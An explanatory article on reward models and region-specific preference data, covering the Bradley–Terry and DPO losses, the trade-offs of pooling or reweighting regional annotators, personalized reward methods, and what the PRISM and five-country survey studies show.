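# Culturally weighted reward models and region-specific preference data

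## Reward models, preference data and what makes a preference regional

A reward model scores answers to a prompt to predict which ones people prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models late in training, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions in a way its users like. The reward model learns from annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, many thousands of times over. So it matters who the annotators are, where they live and what language they read. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes current preference datasets as almost exclusively English.

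A culturally weighted reward model gives more weight to the judgements of a particular population. Its developers either collect new judgements from that population or change the weight of judgements they already have. If the aim is to predict the preferences of people in one country or region, the result is a regional reward model. Researchers usually compare it with a global reward model, which they train on broad pooled data. "Global" describes the model's role in the comparison and doesn't imply that it represents the world. Whether a regional model is worth building depends on whether a closer match with the judgements of people in a region (regional fit) reduces the system's mathematics, coding or factual accuracy, and on whether a reward model built for one region works in another.

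### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. Neither is wrong, and it would be hard to write a rule that picks the better one, so developers ask people. Some projects ask for rankings and split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

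The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the labels to scores. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the annotator prefers the first. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A raw score therefore means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two separately trained reward models are not comparable.

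Training runs the formula in reverse. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the model until the observed choices become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other, so wrong predictions change the scores more than correct ones do. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data.

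The loss uses only a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, so it doesn't account for who made the choice. A 73% preference may mean that everyone wavers between the two answers, or that 73 people in 100 firmly want the first and 27 firmly want the second. If most of those 27 live in the same country, the single pooled score doesn't show it. The loss also leaves out how strong a preference is, and Lambert notes that the usual practice is to reduce graded judgements to a simple choice. Meta added a margin for strong preferences when it trained Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

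### Two kinds of reward model and three uses of preferences

The most common type of reward model is a language model with a small added layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. This is called a scalar reward model, or a classifier-based one in some papers. A generative reward model instead writes out a judgement, often with reasons, before choosing an answer. It can be an ordinary chatbot given instructions on how to judge, or a model trained specifically for judging.

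For regional work, one difference is convenience. A developer can describe local norms to a generative model in plain words, while a scalar model normally has to learn them from its training pairs. It is less clear which kind judges better. According to Lambert, generative models tend to trail on reward-model evaluations. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found that they took seven of the top ten places on a benchmark of culturally specific answers. The leaders were large general-purpose chatbots, so the ranking doesn't compare the two designs alone.

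The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which means generating N answers, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 16 candidates per prompt in one of their experiments. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and can only choose from what that model produces. If none of 16 replies to a bereaved user mentions faith, even a reward model that fits the region perfectly can't select one that does.

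In reinforcement learning, the language model answers prompts from a training set, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for many rounds, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will find answers that score well but that people don't like.

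Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen starting model, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

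This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score; the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Lambert stresses that DPO fits an implicit reward model in this way, so it also takes no account of who made the judgments. A DPO experiment can show that regional preference pairs change a chatbot's behaviour, but it provides much less evidence about whether a standalone reward model trained on those pairs would rank another system's answers correctly.

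### Facts, manners and values

"Local expectations" covers at least three things: local facts, norms of conduct and tone, and contested values. A reward model can be good at one and poor at another. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and sorts the field's targets into nine capabilities, but the distinctions between facts, norms and values matter most for preference data.

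Local facts and everyday knowledge have right answers. One of the survey's examples is the question of which foods a kosher diet strictly prohibits. A system that includes pork in a kosher recipe has made a factual error, and an annotator who prefers that recipe has made one too. When annotators disagree about such a pair, the remedy is to find annotators who know the subject. (The kosher rules are the same wherever the user lives. The number to call for an ambulance also has a right answer, but a different one in different countries.)

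Norms of conduct and tone are less clear. Lambert uses a blunt and a warm reply to a panicking presenter to illustrate style and makes no claim about countries, but the majority choice could plausibly differ from one place to another. What most people in a given city would find curt is more or less a matter of fact that a survey could establish. The survey wouldn't settle which answer a particular user should get, because people in the same city differ, and someone who knows the local norm well may still want a chatbot that ignores it.

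When values are contested, there may be no right answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and the other says that healing takes time and leaves religion out. An annotator who prefers either reply has not made a mistake. Letting a majority overrule that annotator is therefore a policy choice, unlike in the kosher case.

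There are still facts *about* values, such as the share of Brazilians who would choose the religious reply, and a model can predict them well or badly. The *CultureMINE* survey accordingly lists predicting survey answers separately from behaving in accordance with a culture's values. Chakraborty and colleagues also warn that improving one capability does not automatically improve another, and they report that 82% of the papers that try to improve systems target exactly one. A claim that a reward model has become "more culturally aware" is hard to use without knowing which capability was tested.

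### Country, language and culture

Researchers rarely measure culture directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) examined 90 papers and found that 37 used geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. The two proxies correlate strongly when the regions are countries, so they are easy to conflate.

Language is an imperfect proxy for region. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a Oaxacan village and a patient in Buenos Aires may all ask a medical question in Spanish, yet their settings differ in health beliefs, clinical practice and available resources. Preference pairs written in Spanish therefore do not necessarily represent Mexican preferences. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language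 Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy et al., 2024) explicitly assumes that a language can represent its dominant culture, but acknowledges that French output from France gets more attention than French output from Senegal. It also notes that Egyptians may give their opinions online in English, which means that Arabic data can miss some Egyptian opinions.

Country is a better label for some purposes, since in value surveys, regions within a country tend to resemble one another more than they resemble regions across the border. But a country label hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture".

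Researchers make these substitutions anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Every prompt is in some language, but the data include a user's country, religion or local institutions only if somebody records them. Recruiters can also screen annotators by country far more easily than by culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts that some proxies are unavoidable and recommends reading them as "partial windows". For a regional reward model, this means checking what its builders sampled. A model trained on the choices of Hindi readers may predict those readers' preferences well but represent India as a whole poorly.

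### The World Values Survey

Many studies of regional values rely on the World Values Survey, which has run representative national surveys in almost 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to derive two dimensions along which societies differ. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy and quality of life first. The religious and secular replies to the bereaved user lie at opposite ends of the first dimension.

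Inglehart and Welzel report that the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. That figure describes differences between national averages, not between people within a country, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide variation inside every country they surveyed. The survey also measures what people believe, while preference pairs record which answer they would rather receive. For example, a devout person may want a chatbot to keep religion out of a travel itinerary. Survey data can suggest where to look for regional preferences, but they are an indirect basis for training a reward model.

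### Measuring general competence

General competence means performance on tasks whose right answer does not depend on region, such as mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and instruction following. For a reward model, the usual measure is accuracy on a general preference benchmark. RewardBench, the first such benchmark, pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on the harder benchmarks that ask for the best of four answers. M-RewardBench translates RewardBench into other languages, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues observe that it still tests general capabilities rather than knowledge of a culture.

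Researchers test the language model that a reward model helps to train on ordinary reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, such as the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and compare results before and after training. They need this comparison as well as the reward model's own accuracy on benchmark pairs, because a reward model can stay accurate on a fixed set of pairs and still steer a language model badly once training produces answers unlike any in that set.

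General preference benchmarks include some labels based on known correct answers and others based on annotators' preferences. A regional reward model that loses accuracy on mathematics pairs has lost competence, but one that loses accuracy on open-ended chat may only have stopped agreeing with the benchmark's annotators, as its builders intended. Without results for each type of task, a fall of a few points in the overall score doesn't show that the model lost competence to gain regional fit.

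## What theory says about pooling and weighting regional preferences

The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on where an annotator lives. When two regions disagree, a single reward model still has to give each answer one score, and a small example shows which score it learns. Suppose annotators compare two answers, $x$ and $y$, to the same prompt. Region A supplies 90% of the comparisons, and its annotators choose $x$ 80% of the time. Region B supplies the other 10%, and its annotators choose $x$ 20% of the time. The numbers in this example and its variants are invented, and the results calculated from them do not come from any published study.

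### When regions want opposite things

Write $d$ for the score of $x$ minus the score of $y$. If a share $p$ of the comparisons favours $x$, the average loss is

$$\ell_p(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, at a gap of $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the pooled data, $x$ wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, so the model learns a gap of about +1.05. It would learn +1.39 from A's data alone and −1.39 from B's data alone.

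A developer who thinks this is unfair to B can count each comparison from B nine times, so that the two regions have equal weight. The weighted share is then 50% and the gap is zero.

| Training | Predicted share choosing $x$ | Score gap | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 74% | +1.05 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Regions weighted equally | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A score for each region | 80% in A, 20% in B | +1.39 in A, −1.39 in B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

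The pooled model serves A almost as well as a separate model would, but it ranks the answers in the wrong order for B. Equal weighting removes that error, but the model then favors neither answer, even though 80% of people in each region agree with one another. No other weighting fits both regions. If A has weight $w$ and B has weight $1-w$, the model predicts $0.2 + 0.6w$ for both, a single number between 20% and 80%. It matches B's own gap only when A has no weight.

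When regions have opposite preferences, changing the weights only shifts a single compromise toward one region or the other. To serve both, the reward score has to depend on the region. A developer can use a separate reward model for each region, or one model that takes the region or a written profile of local values as an input.

### When pooling helps the smaller region

The regions will agree on many pairs. Suppose B's annotators also choose $x$ 80% of the time and B has supplied 100 comparisons. An estimate from those 100 comparisons alone has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Adding 900 comparisons from A reduces it to 1.3 points and introduces no bias.

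Pooling can also help when the regions differ only in the strength of a preference. If A chooses $x$ 80% of the time and B 60%, a model pooled with the same 90:10 mix predicts 78%, which overstates B's preference but puts the answers in the right order. If B has only 20 comparisons, they will favour the wrong answer about 13% of the time and tie another 12%. Adding 180 comparisons from A makes either outcome very unlikely. Only the order matters for best-of-N, so the overstatement does not affect B on this pair. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where a larger reward gap pushes the language model harder towards $x$.

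A real reward model is trained on few comparisons of any one pair and has to generalise across prompts, but the trade-off is the same. Pooling supplements a small region's data with data from elsewhere, but this is harmful on the pairs where the region's preference is the opposite of the preference elsewhere.

### What a pooled reward model adds up

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. In most datasets, this includes annotators' region, their income and their differing interpretations of the instructions. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which differs from simple majority when there are more than two answers. An answer's Borda count is the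 average probability that annotators prefer it to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

Under this rule, the result for $x$ and $y$ can depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose instead that A supplies 60% of the annotators, who all rank $x$ first, $y$ second and a third answer, $z$, last. B's annotators rank $y$ first, $z$ second and $x$ last. A majority prefers $x$ to $y$, but $x$ wins 60% of its comparisons, while $y$ wins 40% of those against $x$ and all of those against $z$, an average of 70%. The pooled model therefore scores $y$ highest. If the developer had never generated $z$, $x$ would have won, so the choice of candidate answers can decide which region's preferred answer wins. The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If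 A's annotators claimed to prefer $z$ to $y$, the average for $y$ would fall to 40% and $x$ would win.

Borda count also takes little notice of how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students in the United States apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which is a small convenience for the majority and a serious loss for the students who need the money. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is positive, yet the comparisons favour omitting it. No cleverer algorithm can fix this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons with hidden context don't contain enough information to recover the order of average benefits. They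 do identify a favourable case: if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the pooled ranking matches the average. A regional preference for religious over secular replies isn't noise of that kind, since it raises some answers and lowers others. (Nor is it obvious that stronger feelings should always count for more. The paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.)

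*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward learning as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's interests into one ranking. DPO inherits the problem of having no "theory of whose preferences count."

### How much pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. They measure how badly a system trained for that user can serve real users on average. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and makes choices by a personal Bradley–Terry model, with a constant $\beta$ that controls how reliably choices follow utilities. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves,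 in the worst case over possible populations.

If each user supplies only one comparison, then for any method there is a population on which the distortion is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Even when users are this consistent, the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility. For large $\beta$, the worst case for ordinary reward modelling or DPO is at least about twice this bound, and can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when training limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't predict the loss on any actual set of countries.

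An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a language model whose answers win at least half the time in head-to-head comparisons with any other model's. This protects average utility better but still produces one system for everyone. In the two-region example, with no limit on drift, it would always give answer $x$, which wins 74% of the time, and B would be no better off than before.

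More informative data could reduce the loss. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes jointly modeling which answer an annotator picks and how long the choice takes, so that a quick choice can count as evidence of a strong preference. The method assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they commit to an answer. That assumption seems risky across regions, because people reading in a second language may answer slowly even when their preferences are strong.

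The data also don't record which choices came from the same person or region. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the mix of preferences among unlabelled annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Region labels would distinguish the two-region population from a uniform one with the same pooled share, where every annotator has a 74% chance of choosing the more popular answer. Repeated choices by the same person would also help. If each annotator judged the pair twice, independently, the two choices would match 68% of the time in the two-region population and about 62% of the time in the uniform one.

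Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect hidden context without labels. Their reward model outputs a range of plausible scores for each answer, and the range widens where annotators' choices conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In the version that outputs a mean and a variance, differences between answers explained at least 77% of the variation in scores on either half of the data, but only 53% on the combined data. A model like this could flag prompts where regions are likely to disagree, but it couldn't identify which answer B prefers.

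### Choosing the weights

If a developer does know each annotator's region, the simplest change is to fix the weights in advance. The training loss becomes

$$\sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}(r,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from region $g$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on it and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. Ordinary pooling sets each weight to the region's share of the data, which often reflects little more than where recruitment was easiest. Weighting by population gives each person the same influence, while equal weights for countries give each New Zealander more than 200 times the influence of each Indian. Statistics can't settle which is right. Both schemes assume that a region's annotators represent the region, and a large weight on a few unrepresentative people makes matters worse. Weights can also vary from pair to pair, as in the method of Oh, Deepak and colleagues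 (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, which depends on how far a country's label departs from a global reward model's scores.

Weighting makes estimates noisier. Survey statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

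Take 900 pairs from A and 100 from B, and weight them so that each region counts for half. Each pair from A has a weight of 5/9 and each pair from B a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The developer paid for 1,000 comparisons and has the precision of 360, because half of the estimate now rests on 100 pairs. More data from A barely helps: another 100 pairs would raise the figure to 364, and even an unlimited supply would leave it below 400. Another 100 pairs from B would raise it to about 655. (The formula assumes that single comparisons are equally noisy in both regions, as they are in the example. For a neural network that generalises across prompts it is only a rough guide.)

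Instead of fixing the weights, a developer can let training find them. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group is worst served:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group and raises that group's weight in proportion to the exponential of the loss. It then rescales all the weights and updates the language model. Groups that keep incurring high losses gain influence during training.

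If the two regions in the example must share one score, this objective also yields 50%. A's loss minus B's is $-0.6d$, so B has the higher loss when the gap $d$ is positive, and A does when it is negative. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest when the gap is zero. Group robust preference optimization and equal weighting can give different results, however. When A chooses $x$ 80% of the time and B 60%, equal weighting predicts 70% and the robust objective predicts 60%. That prediction fits B exactly, and B still has the higher loss only because its people are more divided. The method doesn't distinguish a badly served region from one whose annotators disagree among themselves.

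Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, so their language model can learn a different preference for each region instead of stopping at 50%. The robust weights then determine how much each region's errors count during training. In simulations with two groups of equal size but different preferences, weighting by inverse group size had no effect because there was no imbalance to correct, but the robust method reduced the worst group's loss.

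They also trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each preference pair set a country's most popular answer to a question against a random alternative. The worst-served country did better than under ordinary preference training, and the gap between countries narrowed. The algorithm raised the weights of two countries where the model had done poorly from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so a scheme based on sample size would have missed them. The experiment did not test open-ended chatbot answers. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group may reduce average performance, and that the method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

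### Learning scores for a group or a user

Separate scores solve the two-region problem but make data scarce again, because a reward model for B would learn only from B's comparisons. Several methods try to keep the benefit of pooling by using all the data to learn what people have in common, and each group's or user's own data only to learn how that group or user differs.

Group Preference Optimization has a confusingly similar name to Ramesh and colleagues' method but contains no worst-group objective. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small additional network that reads a few examples of a group's preferences and predicts the rest. During training they draw a group at random, show the network $m$ of its preferences $y$ for question-and-answer texts $x$, and maximise

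$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\log p_\theta\big(y^g_{m+1:n}\mid x^g_{1:n},\,y^g_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

Training samples groups uniformly, so a group with little data counts as much as one with a lot. The network can adapt to a new group from examples alone, without further training. Given enough of B's choices, it should predict B's preference for $y$ if some of the training groups resemble B.

On survey questions from 14 countries, Zhao and colleagues' method beat the next-best approach by 8.4% on average, using 15 to 20 examples per group. They also trained a separate reward model for each group on the same few examples, but these models did worse than language models fine-tuned for each group. They suggest the reward models overfit, which is some evidence against building a regional reward model from a handful of local judgements. All the questions were multiple-choice and in English, and the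 method predicted the share of a country choosing each option. Predicting which of two long chatbot replies people in that country prefer may be harder.

Variational preference learning (VPL) doesn't need group labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model an extra input $z$, a set of numbers that an encoder network infers from several comparisons by the same annotator. The resulting score, $r(x,z)$, can differ between people who see the same answer. If half the users like detailed replies and half like short ones, an ordinary reward model scores the two styles equally, while VPL can learn both preferences. On language datasets with conflicting users, it predicted preferences 10–25% better than earlier approaches. VPL is attractive for regional work because it doesn't treat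 everyone in a country as alike, but $z$ may capture a taste for long answers and miss region altogether, since the encoder is trained to extract whatever best explains the choices.

PAL places more structure on the differences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that a population contains $K$ typical sets of preferences, or prototypes, and that each user is a mixture of them:

$$a^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{(i)}_k\,p_k, \qquad w^{(i)}_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w^{(i)}_k = 1$$

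The model learns the prototypes $p_k$ from everyone's data and uses a new user's comparisons only to estimate that user's $K$ weights. In the two-region example, A and B could each be a prototype, and the model could put weight on both prototypes for a person with ties to both regions.

Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear version, that the number of comparisons needed per user grows with $K$ instead of with $D$, the much larger number of dimensions in which the model represents an answer. This formalizes the claim that pooling lets small groups benefit from other groups' data. For users in the training data, however, the result requires on the order of $D^2$ users, which could mean a hundred thousand or more when $D$ is several hundred. If each country were treated as a user, there would be at most about 200. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* also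 provides guarantees for learning from limited local data, under different assumptions about what the local reward models share.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted the choices of new users with 92% accuracy after 10 comparisons each, against about 55% for earlier methods. But the labels came from a rule under which most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Two prototypes were bound to fit that population well, and real regions may not divide so neatly. Oh and colleagues object more generally that researchers have tested PAL and VPL mainly on synthetic or image preferences and have reported averages over users, which can hide poor results for a whole population. PAL also can't represent anyone whose preferences lie outside every mixture of the learned prototypes. This may be true of people in a region absent from the training data, in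 which case PAL would use a few local comparisons to find the nearest mixture and still get that region's preferences wrong.

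## What multi-country surveys show about preferences and preference data

PAL and the other methods above can learn a regional preference only if it appears in the data. That depends on who judges the answers and which answers they see. Two multi-country projects have studied these factors. PRISM (2024) recorded who each annotator was. Community Alignment, which a team at Meta released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, examined whether the answers on offer differ enough for annotators' choices to reflect their values.

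### PRISM and its participants

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their background and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn.

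A slider captures how strong a preference is, and a developer can turn ratings into preference pairs but not the reverse. But ratings are harder to compare between people, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because one person's 80 may be another's 60.

PRISM's UK and US samples roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that the UK and US still supply over 40% of participants. That leaves fewer than 900 people for everywhere else, an average of at most about 27 per country study. Each person rated 18 sets of answers on average, so a typical country has fewer than 500 rated sets. Almost all the conversations are in English, so the participants in Japan, for example,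 are English-speaking Prolific workers. Some researchers have trained on PRISM country by country, but this is too little data to show much about national preferences.

The ratings vary with location. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others. One small Llama model fell seven places when they counted only participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. But random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. People in the same country also disagreed. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

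### A survey in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected answers that differed in values, so that people with different values could choose different answers, whereas PRISM's participants judged whatever the models produced. They began with a pilot of about 200 people in each of five countries, covering gender roles, individualism versus collectivism, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values). People disagreed most on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, so 70% of the prompts in the main survey used one of them.

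The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. The survey had 60 everyday prompts, including "Who were the Normans?", a request for help with stage fright, and a request for a funny wedding toast from a user who once dated the groom. Each participant saw 20 of them in their own language, except for half the Indian sample, who saw them in English.

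Every prompt came with four answers of two or three sentences. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. Each participant's position on a dimension was the average of these scores.

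In all five countries, positions clustered around the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The five distributions looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts are the likely reason. The dimensions come from questions about matters such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, which have little to do with a request for help with stage fright.

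The individual positions are rough estimates. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly split. The main analysis excludes every case where the participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. A typical American's position on each dimension is therefore based on about three choices. With so few choices, someone with no leaning could easily score far from the middle, so part of the spread is due to chance.

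There was good reason to leave those choices out, because Llama's answer usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side, which gave many participants two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. When Zhang and colleagues put the choices back, the results shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country stayed on the survival side. But leaving them out removes the cases in which people were happiest with what a chatbot would have told them anyway, and it hides a sizeable difference between countries.

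### Where the 41% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of its generation, so the results may not hold for late-2026 models. Each model answered each prompt 20 times in its own words. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced answer that participants had seen. The model's answer scored 1 if the judge found it more secular-rational or self-expressive than the balanced answer, 0 if less so, and 0.5 for a tie. Averaging these scores over prompts put the models on the same scale as the participants.

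When answering in English, nearly every model favored both secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of participants scored at least that high on both. That figure is the basis for their statement that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences.

The 41% figure is roughly what any population centred on the middle of the scales would produce. If the lowest model scores lay exactly at the midpoint of each scale and everyone chose at random among the three hand-picked answers, then with three choices per dimension about 40% of people would count as aligned, and with seven about 35%. The more informative result is that the models sit almost entirely on one side of the midpoint. The figure does not mean that people would choose a model's answer 41% of the time (Americans chose Llama's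 answer over three alternatives 61% of the time), or that the other 59% hold values that models never express.

That result depends on the judge's accuracy. On the hand-picked answers, whose labels Zhang and colleagues already knew, the judge was right 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. Those answers were chosen to be clearly distinct, so a model's own answers are probably harder to classify. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards the middle and so understate their lean. For example, if the judge were wrong 20% of the time, a true score of 0.9 would appear as 0.74.

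The scoring rule has the opposite effect. A pair counts as a tie only when the judge's two readings of it, one in each order, contradict each other with equal confidence. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one can therefore earn a full point, while a participant who picks the balanced answer gets half a point. Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences. The direction of the lean seems trustworthy, but the exact percentage seems much less reliable.

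The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote in English about civic engagement and inclusivity, and in Hindi about free access, neutrality and saving time.

### Answers that annotators never see

This one-sidedness matters for reward models because language models usually write the answers that annotators compare. Developers typically get these answers by asking a model the same question several times. The answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. But answers with different wording can still express the same values, and Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values.

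Suppose a user writes "Help me talk to my mom" and the model produces four answers about setting boundaries. An annotator who would have preferred an answer about respect for parents has to choose one of these, and picks the shortest. The dataset now records a preference for short advice about boundaries. If a developer later gives this annotator's region ten times the weight, that recorded preference will count ten times as much in training the reward model.

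The formula for the loss shows why no weight can help. Let $t(y)$ measure how traditional answer $y$ is, and write the score as $r(x,y) = \theta\,t(y) + s(x,y)$. Here $\theta$ is the value the region places on tradition, and $s$ covers everything else about the answer. With weight $w$, the loss on a pair is

$$-w\log\sigma\Big(\theta\,\big[t(y_c)-t(y_r)\big] + s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\Big)$$

If the two answers are equally traditional, the term in square brackets is zero and $\theta$ drops out, so the pair contains no information about $\theta$. Multiplying the loss by a larger $w$ doesn't change that. Group robust preference optimization has the same problem because it also only changes the weights. Methods that infer each user's tastes from their choices have this problem too.

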